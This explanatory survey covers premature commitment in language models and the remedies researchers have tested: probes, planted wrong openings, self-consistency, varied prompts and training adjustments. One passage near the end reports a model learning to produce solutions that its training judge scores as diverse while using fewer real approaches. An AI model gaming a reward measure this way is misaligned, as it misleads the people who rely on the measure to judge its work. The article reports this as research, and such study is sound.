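# Tree of thoughts, self-consistency and self-critique as remedies for premature commitment in language models

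## What premature commitment is and what the remedies do

Premature commitment is a failure in which a language model settles on an answer or an approach before its reasoning or the evidence supports it. Later steps no longer change the choice, and the rest of the response tends to defend it. Researchers have tried several remedies: having the model propose more than one hypothesis, sampling many solutions and taking a vote, searching a tree of partial solutions, adding a round of criticism and revision, and checking whether there is enough information to answer.

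A question about a car wash illustrates premature commitment. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, this question 210 times. The model recommended walking in 194 runs and driving in 10, and settled on neither in the other 6.

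Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Switching it on barely helped in sampled runs, where the choice of words is partly random. The model chose walking in 95 of 100 of these runs with thinking off and in 89 of 100 with thinking on. It chose walking in all ten runs without randomness. Jo also varied the instructions that precede the question. Even when they stated that the car was parked in the user's driveway, the model chose walking in 37 of 40 sampled runs. In a thinking run that Jo describes in detail, the reasoning covers walking speed, weather and effort, and mentions once that the car might already be near the car wash, but never establishes where the car is.

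In a first version of the experiment, thinking seemed to help much more, with wrong answers as low as 45% under one set of instructions. Most of that apparent benefit was an artifact of Jo's cap on response length, which cut off 31 responses before they reached an answer that could be marked wrong. With a cap four times as high, only the small difference above remained.

This result comes from one question put to one model. The question is older than the study. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a February 2026 social media post in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a page from a company that sells access to many models, reports asking each model ten times. Five were right every time and 33 never were. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% correctly chose driving, so some people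 get it wrong too.

Stronger models have appeared since, and the best of them rarely get easy questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people can answer, and the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The old pattern still appeared in about 8% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, where the model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

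### Why an early choice shapes what follows

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token = v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. The user or developer sets the temperature, T. A lower temperature favors the most probable token more, and a higher one spreads the probability more evenly. At the limit of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called "greedy" decoding.

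The effect of temperature depends on the size of the lead. Li and colleagues measured the lead for the car wash question on seven models with public weights, comparing the scores for "walk" and "drive" directly after the question, before any reasoning. Six of the seven, including Qwen3-8B, preferred "walk", and their average leads ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 in log-odds. If those two words are the only options, a model with a lead of 2.2 produces "drive" about one time in 24 at temperature 0.7, one time in ten at temperature 1 and one time in four at temperature 2. A model with a lead of 13.8 produces "drive" about once in a million draws at temperature 1 and once in a thousand at temperature 2.

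Once the program has drawn a token, that token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

P(x₁ | question) × P(x₂ | question, x₁) × P(x₃ | question, x₁, x₂) × …

This procedure never deletes a token. If the response opens with a recommendation to walk, every later sentence depends on that recommendation, and arguments for walking become more likely than arguments against it. The model can still reverse itself, but only by adding text that outweighs what it has already written.

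*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a simple model of premature commitment called "hypothesis lock-in". The first few tokens act as a hypothesis, and the language model generates each later token conditional on it. In the pure form of this account, the hypothesis alone determines whether the answer is right, and further reasoning raises only the stated confidence. The paper acknowledges that this is too strong a description of real systems, which do revise a first hypothesis partway through. It attributes part of the accuracy gains in its own small test of 47 trick questions to such revisions.

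The same dependence also spreads smaller mistakes. *FoE* (2026) describes how later steps reuse a wrong value, assumption or rule that is already in the text, which leads to further errors. This can also happen across the turns of a conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that a detail the model invented in one reply may recur in several later ones and lead to a wrong answer.

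Chain of thought is the intermediate text between a question and its final answer. It uses the same mechanism that makes early errors persist, because a correct intermediate result also stays in the input, where later tokens can build on it. Reasoning that comes after the answer cannot affect it.

A reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models use. The model writes a series of reasoning steps between an opening and a closing marker, then a conclusion, from which a program extracts the final answer. The steps often begin with words such as "Alternatively", where the model tries another approach. Some models, including Qwen3-8B, let users switch this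 thinking mode off. Long reasoning sometimes overturns a first inclination, and nine of the ten correct answers in Jo's experiment came with thinking on.

A rival explanation for the car wash result is that the models weigh the factors badly, and that timing has little to do with it. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking a short way is sensible. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similarly shaped curve in both cases. The need to bring the car only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, and the six failing models did not favor driving until the distance reached between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. So the requirement does affect the models' choice, but too weakly to outweigh a short distance.

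The two interpretations are compatible, because Li and colleagues measured the preference before any reasoning and Jo measured what was left of it afterwards. But the count of wrong answers cannot by itself show whether the model fixed its choice at the start or reached it only at the end. Jo looked for more direct evidence with a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's internal activations. Just before the first model's answer appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six in which the first model went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text, the second model answered "walk" only 17% of the time. Jo rightly calls this evidence preliminary, since the second model's answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded.

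### Telling it apart from other errors

A language model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, makes a mistake in a late step or commits too early. These errors can look much the same in the output, but they need different remedies.

More reasoning will not supply a fact the model lacks. A simple way to check whether it has the fact is to ask for it on its own. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, padded with numbers that invite calculation. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, on items the researchers had selected for being hard. For four of the models, the researchers took the cases where the response had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models answered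 correctly in over 90% of those cases, so they usually had the knowledge. This is weaker evidence about the responses that never mentioned the problem, where the model may have lacked the fact.

Changing the wording of a prompt can show the same thing. In an earlier study, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly with a bare prompt, but did so 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result in order. The format could hardly have helped so much if the model did not know that cars have to be at the car wash. Yet in Jo's later experiment, Qwen3-8B still chose walking in 77 of the 80 sampled runs with that format. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the format was also fragile on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of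 100 when the format was used alone, but at most 30% of the time when it was part of a long prompt like those in commercial products.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another check for mathematics, where there may be no single fact to ask about. They cut failed solutions by a very small reasoning model back to the last valid step before an error, then let the model continue several times from there. In more than 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the model could solve the problem but had made a mistake along the way. In the remaining cases, the model may lack the ability, or it might have succeeded with a few more attempts.

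When a model makes a mistake late in a response, the reasoning before it is still sound. The failures that Kelly and colleagues examined included 132 in which a model, usually one of the smallest, made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer. Rereading the last lines would catch that mistake, but it would not help with a response in which every line follows from a bad start.

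In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) scored a model's answer options at intervals along its chain of thought. They counted an error as a premature commitment if the eventual wrong answer was ahead by the halfway point and stayed ahead. By that test, 33.8% of one image-reading model's errors were premature commitments, and the other two thirds or so had other causes.

The halfway point is a convention, and settling early is not an error in itself, because a model that reaches the right answer at once may spend the rest of its text checking or explaining it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents, models that take actions as well as write, typically settled on an action about midway through their reasoning. Even when the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance of at least one more switch, so a strong preference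 is not final. "Premature" therefore has to mean both that the answer lacked support when the model settled on it and that nothing afterwards changed the outcome.

A model can also commit prematurely to a method. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026), a study of grid puzzles, uses the term "premature commitment" for going down a wrong solution path early on, and distinguishes this from forgetting a rule of the puzzle along the way. A model can make this mistake before it has a final answer in sight.

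A model can also settle on an answer either before its reasoning is done or before it has all the evidence. The car wash question belongs to the first kind, since everything needed to answer it is in the question or is common knowledge. The second kind arises when a user reveals a task piece by piece and the model answers after the first piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an average score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of that gap may reflect differences between tasks that invite an early attempt and tasks that don't. In medicine, this second kind is called premature closure, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines as committing to a conclusion before sufficient information is available.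 Longer thinking can in principle fix the first kind, but it cannot supply details the user has not yet mentioned.

### What each remedy is meant to repair

All the remedies make the model generate more text than a single answer needs. A method's token budget is the total amount of text it may generate for one question, including all its samples, branches and critiques.

Generating several hypotheses means asking the model for a few distinct answers or approaches before it develops any of them, so that later steps do not depend on the first idea alone. On the car wash question, the model would have to set out what both driving and walking involve.

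Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question, at a temperature above zero, and returns the most common final answer. It leaves each chain as it is, but because every chain starts from scratch, a bad opening in one does not affect the others. The hope is that right chains will agree while wrong ones reach a variety of answers.

Tree of thoughts acts while the model is still working on a solution. The model proposes several next steps, an evaluator scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search continues only some of them. The evaluator may be the same model, a separate model trained to give scores, or an ordinary program. If the evaluator gives a low score to a partial solution that contains an early mistake, the search can drop that branch and continue with the others.

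Critique and revision happen after the model has written a draft, when it would otherwise continue producing text that supports that draft. In intrinsic self-correction, the model critiques and revises its own answer without outside information, often with the draft still in its input. External feedback adds information the model did not produce itself, such as the result of running a program or a document from a search.

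An evidence-sufficiency check is meant to keep a model from answering before it has enough evidence. The model or a separate component first decides whether the available information supports an answer. If the information is insufficient, the system can ask the user, look for more information or decline to answer.

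## Testing whether early commitment causes the errors

A model that favored a wrong answer from the start may have committed prematurely, or it may have lacked the ability to answer correctly. To tell the two apart, a tester has to find out when the model settled on its answer and whether a different start would have changed it. Four tests can help, but they require different kinds of access. Cutting the chain of thought short and planting a wrong start require control over the text that the model continues. Reading token probabilities requires an interface that returns them, and comparing internal states requires the model's weights. Companies with closed models often withhold some of this access, so most of the evidence comes from open models that are smaller or older than the current best.

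### Cutting the chain of thought

The simplest test is a truncation probe, which cuts off a finished chain of thought at regular intervals and makes the model answer immediately at each cut. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut at every tenth of the length from 0% to 100%. They sampled several answers at each cut and recorded the share that matched the full chain's answer. If this share starts low and climbs, the reasoning probably contributed to the answer. If it is already high at 0%, the model would usually have given the same answer without writing any reasoning.

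To sort the chains into two groups, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the position of a checkpoint and its share of matching answers. The correlation is 1 if the share rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if it has no trend. They called chains below 0.4 prematurely confident and the others progressively confident. Because the correlation depends only on the order of the values, a chain whose share rises at every checkpoint from 90% to 100% scores 1 and counts as progressive, even though the model favored its answer from the start. Checking the share at the 0% checkpoint as well would reveal such cases. With ten samples per checkpoint, the standard error of a share can reach 16 percentage points, so a small dip in a single chain means little.

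The probe has to demand an answer immediately. If the tester instead lets the model carry on from the cut without randomness, it writes the same text as before and reaches the same answer, and every chain looks settled from the beginning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this problem by computing the model's preference from its probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they add up the probabilities of all accepted wordings of each answer and compare the totals:

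δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

They date the commitment to the first point where δ favors the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% to 12%) and the preference never flips afterward. On short arithmetic tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its answer could be read in the text. On a version of the task hard enough for the model to make mistakes, δ settled early on wrong answers as well as right ones. So the measure predicts the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. It also depends on which wordings the tester counts as a yes or a no.

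Gai and colleagues ran their probe on two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to count the logical flaws in each chain, such as misreading the question or drawing a conclusion that the preceding text contradicts.

| Benchmark | Flaws per chain, prematurely confident | Flaws per chain, progressively confident | Ratio |
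|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The association is strong only on CSQA. On MuSR it is weak enough to reverse at some other cutoffs. Wrong answers tend to come with flawed reasoning anyway, so the researchers also looked at correct answers alone. With a cutoff of 0.5 on CSQA, o3-mini found a flaw in 12.5% of the prematurely confident chains and 3.7% of the others.

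These counts depend on the judgment of the model that made them. One of the paper's examples is a clear contradiction, in which the answering model wrote that committing murder causes a person to go to jail, then chose "go to jail" as the thing that murder would prevent. Another example is doubtful. The question asks which ideas a man called James might dislike, and the model rejected one option because he would probably favor it, which is consistent, though the paper presents it as a contradiction. When DeepSeek-R1 did the counting on CSQA instead of o3-mini, 30.0% of chains in the prematurely confident group had at least one flaw, compared with 20.4% in the other group. The gap was larger with o3-mini, at 40.0% and 16.2%.

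The probe works for actions as well as answers. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* applied it to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. The researchers forced a choice among the four possible moves at 98,310 points in the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions. In 753 decisions, the reasoning also contained a recognizable statement of the choice, and in all but one of these, the forced choice settled before the statement appeared, by a median of 523 tokens. A reader who dates the commitment by that statement will therefore usually place it too late.

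The model typically settled on a move about midway through the chain, after its preferred move had changed six times on average, so settling then does not mean that it ignored the alternatives. The preferred move was also one of the best available at 76.7% of the points tested, so settling midway is not usually a mistake. Every chain has a settling point by construction, because the researchers found it by looking back from the end.

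The probe can also show that an error arose during the reasoning rather than before it. In the image-reading errors that Pan and colleagues studied, the correct option had an average score of 0.285 before any reasoning, slightly above the 0.268 for the wrong option the model eventually chose. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead until the end. On average, the early reasoning led these models away from the right answer. Restarting the reasoning might help in such cases, but it would help less when the wrong answer already scores higher before the model writes anything.

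### Training against early confidence

To test whether early confidence causes flawed reasoning or merely accompanies it, Gai and colleagues trained models to become confident later and measured the effect on their accuracy.

They started from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of responses to each question and each response earns a reward, here for being correct. The training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative:

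A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The researchers added a truncation probe with six checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of the chain. At each one they measured c, the share of forced answers that were correct, and adjusted the advantage:

A′ = A − η (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

The constant η sets the strength of the adjustment. The weights add up to zero, so a response with the same share at every checkpoint gets no adjustment. If the shares rise from 0.1 through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1, the sum in brackets is −0.65 and the response gains 0.65η. A chain that reaches the answer gradually therefore gains more than one that has it from the start.

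| Task | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with ordinary GRPO | Accuracy with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hard | 3 billion | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Countdown, easy | 3 billion | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Science questions | 1.7 billion | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions | 4 billion | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions | 8 billion | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics | 7 billion | 32.2% | 35.1% |

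In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The gain on the hard version is far larger than the other gains. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right. The share of problems solved rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

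The training probe compares the forced answers with the correct answer, whereas the earlier analysis compared them with the model's own. A response that ended up wrong could therefore still earn credit if the model would have answered correctly partway through, and some of the improvement may come from this credit and have little to do with commitment. To check, the researchers applied the adjustment only to responses that ended up correct, where it can only favor late confidence over early confidence. Accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24.0 points, which is the cleanest causal evidence in the study.

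This still leaves open what exactly the training prevented. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown sometimes produced models that stopped reasoning and wrote only an equation. When the researchers made one such model write out its reasoning, it solved 59% of 100 problems, compared with 98% for a model that had kept its reasoning. Something similar may have happened on the hard version, where the ordinarily trained model solved 19.1% of the problems with one attempt and only 24.0% with 128. With the adjustment, 128 attempts solved 81.2%. The adjustment may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the model exploring. This is useful, but it differs from getting a model that already writes long chains to change its approach more often. The smaller gains in science and mathematics are probably a better guide to what the method can do elsewhere. The researchers did not try it on a model with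 more than 8 billion parameters.

### Planting a wrong start

A tester can change how a response begins without retraining the model. The tester writes a good opening and a bad one, has the model continue from each, and compares the results.

Maniparambil and colleagues tested whether early commitment causes errors by giving DeepSeek V3.2 partial solutions to two types of grid puzzle. In Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges and all of them are linked. In Undead, the solver places monsters so that the number visible from each edge of the grid, some through mirrors, matches a clue. In the baseline condition, the model received about the first 15% of a correct solution. In the premature-commitment condition, it received a path that went wrong at the first move but had not yet obviously broken the rules. Each condition covered 300 puzzles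 of each type.

| Puzzle | Solved after a correct start | Solved after a wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges, easy | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| Bridges, medium | 82.0% | 43.0% |
| Bridges, hard | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| Undead, easy | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Undead, medium | 44.0% | 26.0% |
| Undead, hard | 9.0% | 0.0% |

Overall, the wrong start lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead. It did no harm on easy Bridges puzzles, so the model can recover from a bad opening when there is little to search. With the wrong start, the model solved about half as many medium Bridges puzzles as it did without it, and a quarter as many hard ones.

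Losing the helpful correct moves is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model did no worse when it solved similar puzzles from scratch, with 74.0% on Bridges and 44.0% on Undead. The extra text could also distract the model. Repeating correct moves to make the text longer had no effect on either puzzle, but a second control of the same length, with random material, also lowered the score on Undead by 9.0 points while making almost no difference on Bridges. The Bridges result is therefore much better evidence that the wrong start itself causes the drop.

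The experiment measures how much a wrong start harms the model's performance, but not how often the model makes one on its own. To study that, the researchers had GPT-5-mini label the errors in 455 failed chains from five puzzle families. It found premature commitment in 32% of them, counting only chains in which the model adopted a provably wrong configuration and kept it for at least three steps.

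The frequency of these labels is a poor guide to which errors matter. Repeating moves without making progress was about as common, at 33%, but planting this behavior in the solution did not significantly reduce accuracy on either puzzle. Moves that broke the rules occurred in only 4% of failed chains, yet planting a single one reduced accuracy by about 11 points on both puzzles. The most common label was giving up, in 76% of failures, but the model never gave up before it had written 22,000 tokens, so giving up was probably a consequence of failure.

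Premature commitment is harmful but not easy to prevent. The same researchers tried nine additions to the Bridges prompt, testing each on 50 medium and 50 hard puzzles. Some were instructions to plan, to backtrack at dead ends or to check the solution, and others were worked examples. With the plain prompt, the model solved 60 of the 100 puzzles. With the best addition, a short example of recovering from a wrong bridge, it solved 61, and with the other eight it solved between 51 and 59. The instruction to backtrack raised the score on medium puzzles from 80% to 84% but lowered it on hard ones from 40% to 28%. With only 50 puzzles at each level, that decline could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a meaningful benefit.

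Changing how the model received the puzzle did more than telling it how to think. When the researchers wrote the grid as comma-separated numbers, so that cells lined up better with tokens, DeepSeek V3.2's score on Bridges rose from 74.0% to 91.3%. Some of its wrong paths may therefore have begun with a misread grid. However, the same change lowered its score on Undead from 44.0% to 18.0%. On hard Bridges puzzles, a set of tools that tracked the board and reported the remaining bridge counts, legal moves and connections raised the score from 40% to 50%, or five more puzzles out of 50.

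Similar tests with wrong openings also motivate ParaThinker, a method for reasoning along several paths at once, and Liao and colleagues use such tests in their work on first steps.

A tester can also insert text later in the chain to see whether a model that has settled on a choice can still change it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the researchers paired the description of one grid position with reasoning copied from another, where the model had chosen a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave the move that fitted the copied reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. So the written reasoning strongly influenced the decision, even when it belonged to a different situation.

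Next, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7 at that point, it switched every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. So a preference that would otherwise have lasted until the end can still be changed, which leaves room for remedies that add a criticism or new information. But the inserted sentence gave no argument for its answer. The model may have been following a suggestion, and it might give up a correct move just as easily.

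### Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities can be used to look for early commitment with only one response per question and without cutting or inserting text. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) uses them to distinguish committed failure, in which the model locks onto a wrong path early, from persistent uncertainty, in which it remains unsure throughout.

At every token, they recorded five measures of uncertainty, including entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They took the average and the maximum of each measure over the first T tokens, which gives ten numbers per response. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the final answer would be wrong, and repeated this for six values of T between 128 and 2,048 and for the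 whole response.

They scored the classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that guesses scores about the same as the failure rate. The test compares the opening with the whole:

Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first T tokens) − PR-AUC(whole response)

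If a model commits early, the signs of failure should be concentrated in the opening, and later tokens should only dilute them. The classifier's score should then rise as T grows, peak and fall again, producing the inverted U, with Δ positive at the peak. If the model stays uncertain, more text adds information, so the score should keep rising and Δ should be negative for every T.

The researchers tested 23 combinations of a model and a set of questions. They classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent, and Δ had the expected sign in 20 of the 23. They compared this with coin flips and found it very unlikely to be chance, but the comparison overstates the evidence. A combination needed a positive Δ to be classified as committed, so the definition largely guaranteed the 14 successes in that group. Choosing the best of several values of T also made a positive Δ more likely. The prediction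 had more chance to fail in the persistent group, where it held in six of nine cases and Δ was almost zero in the other three. The pooled difference was only 0.013, and the margin of error included zero for most of the committed combinations.

The clearest individual case was Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, on programming problems, where the opening predicted failure distinctly better than the whole response. Even there, the test shows where the signs of failure are strongest, but not that the model had already committed to its answer. A truncation probe on the same responses could check whether the model commits at the point where those signs are strongest.

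The result also describes a model's behavior on a whole set of questions, so it cannot show which individual answers were premature. It does not carry over from one set to another either. Llama 3.1 8B showed the committed pattern on grade-school mathematics and the persistent one on competition mathematics. This affects the choice of remedy, because a vote among several samples cannot correct an error that all of them repeat.

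The method also has practical limits. The classifier needs plenty of both right and wrong answers, so the researchers aimed for failure rates between 15% and 60%. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions got only 2% to 4% wrong, far below that range. At the time of the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and Claude models returned none.

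### Comparing internal states across runs

A tester with access to a model's weights can run the same question several times and check whether the model's internal state is similar each time. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require the model to search for documents and combine them. They ran each question ten times and recorded the hidden state at the end of the fourth step of each run. The hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes from all its input so far. They then averaged the cosine similarity of these lists over all pairs of runs. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists point in exactly the same direction.

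When a question's runs had more similar hidden states, their lengths varied less. The correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the differences between questions in how much run length varied. Most of this association arose because runs that had retrieved similar text had similar hidden states and went on to behave similarly. Overlap in retrieved text predicted the variation in length better, with a correlation of −0.63. Once the researchers controlled for this overlap, hidden states had no significant association with the variation in length.

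Similar hidden states did not indicate whether an answer was right or wrong. The average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the model usually got right and 0.932 on 21 questions that it usually got wrong while mostly giving the same answer, and the difference was not significant. Mehta and Datta therefore describe their measure as one of stability. A tester can use it to find questions on which the runs still diverge, but needs another way to check whether a stable answer is correct.

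The researchers also tried to induce commitment directly by inserting an instruction at the third step to commit to a strategy before continuing. This reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither. Encouraging earlier commitment thus did no clear harm on these questions, most of which the model could already answer. On the hard Bridges puzzles, by contrast, a wrong start turned most of the model's successes into failures.

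Question difficulty matters for all of these tests. On the easier half of the HotpotQA questions, the correlation between similar hidden states and similar run lengths was −0.57, while on the harder half it was practically zero. When a question is easy, a model may be able to answer it before writing any reasoning. All its runs will then go the same way, and a truncation probe will give the right answer with 0% of the reasoning, which looks like premature commitment but isn't an error.

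Gai and colleagues found that premature confidence on chemistry questions became more common as models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, even before any reinforcement learning. They concluded that larger models are inherently more prone to it. But prior knowledge may also explain this result, since all three models answered the same questions and a larger model is likely to know more of the answers in advance. The trend also appeared among correct answers alone, as this simpler explanation predicts.

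A tester should therefore run the probes on questions with known answers and focus on the ones the model gets wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer at 0% and at every later cut, the tester should have it start again with a different opening. If some of the new attempts reach the right answer, the original opening probably kept the model from reaching it. If they all reach the same wrong answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may favor that answer too strongly for a new opening to change it.

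## Generating several hypotheses at the start

A developer can get several hypotheses from a model by prompting it for a list of alternatives, by sampling several openings and continuing only the best, or by training it to reason along separate paths and merge them.

### Asking for alternatives in the prompt

A prompt can ask for several different solutions in a single response, or it can show the model its existing solutions and ask for a new one. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) includes both kinds of prompt. Either way, the model writes each solution with the earlier ones in its input.

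If the developer instead sends the plain question three times, each hypothesis depends on the question alone. Seeing the earlier hypotheses lets the model avoid repeating them, but it can also pull the model back toward them. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measured this pull in OLMo, an open model, on problems with more than one valid solution. When the researchers left an earlier answer in the conversation and sampled again, that answer's share of the new responses rose by 15.1 percentage points if it was the model's default answer, and by 33.0 points if it was a less usual one. The model could still reach the other solutions about as often as before when given a cue for one, but it was less likely to offer them without a cue. An explicit request for something different may counteract this.

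The measured benefits of such prompts are small. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts with a plain one on about 390 forecasts each, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Listing pros and cons improved the score by 0.014, imagining that the forecast had failed by 0.013, and considering several groups of similar past events by 0.009. None of these gains was significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts tested. Starting from how often such events happen improved the score by 0.016, which remained significant after the correction.

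Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried a more elaborate version in AIMO 3, a competition where programs solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The program ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, eight times on each problem and took a vote. Normally all eight attempts used the same prompt. Nitarach gave some of them different prompts, with instructions to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

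| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt for all eight | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five alternatives | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All "small cases first" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify, then solve" | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that more diversity worsens performance, but the table shows only that it brings no clear gain. Scores with the original prompt ranged from 34 to 42, and each alternative setup was run only once. A single run is weak evidence, since another strategy, writing code first, scored 41, 38 and 34 in successive runs.

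Nitarach argues that voting works better when attempts make different mistakes, but that random sampling at temperature 1 already makes them differ. The new strategies add little variety and are individually weaker, so they lower the quality of each vote. Nitarach also tested a temperature of 0.5, where varied prompts should matter more. The equal mix scored 36 and the original prompt 38, again in single runs.

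This explanation is plausible, but a third argument for it fails. Nitarach estimated the correlation between attempts on each problem, found it negative every time, and inferred that varied prompts had no shared errors left to remove. For a problem with v correct attempts out of N, and p = v/N, the estimate simplifies to a constant:

[v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)] = −1 / (N − 1)

With eight attempts it is always −0.143, however many of them were right. It therefore contains no information about whether the attempts shared errors.

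Data from the competition's hosts suggest that the bottleneck is selecting the right answer rather than generating it. In 20 attempts, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once for about 45.5 of the 50 problems, but the vote often did not select it. This result and the failure of nine prompt additions to help on Bridges puzzles are reasons not to expect much from telling a capable model to consider alternatives.

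### Whether the alternatives are genuine

A list can also look varied without containing different ideas. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions to a math problem as different approaches only if they differ in the mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in the point of view, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Human annotators agreed with each other on 80% of 80 pairs of solutions. GPT-5.2, which the researchers then used as a judge, matched the human labels on 85%. Common automatic measures, which compare wording or meaning, sometimes gave two versions of one approach a higher diversity score than two different approaches.

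They used this judge to measure how training affects the number of approaches a model uses. Across 16 correct solutions to a problem, a 3-billion-parameter model used an average of 2.30 approaches before reinforcement learning and 1.79 afterwards. A 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 1.96 to 1.76. Adding a reward for varied wording reduced the average further, to 1.52 in both models. The wording became more varied during that training, but about 81% of the increase came from pairs of solutions that shared an approach.

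The researchers also tried rewarding different approaches directly, with a smaller model as the judge. After this training, the 3-billion-parameter model used only 1.43 to 1.50 approaches by GPT-5.2's count, fewer than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write solutions that the training judge would count as different, and that judge counted 1.66 to 1.79.

Lee and colleagues found that sets of solutions covering more approaches gave better results than sets of equal size and average quality covering fewer. This held for all three models they tested, including GPT-4o-mini, whether a vote or a scoring model chose the answer. But GPT-5.2 had supplied the approaches, and the researchers had discarded those that a small model could not carry out successfully. In a separate test, teaching a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could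 carry out the alternatives. This may partly explain why the AIMO 3 strategies failed, since every problem received the same general strategies whether or not they suited it.

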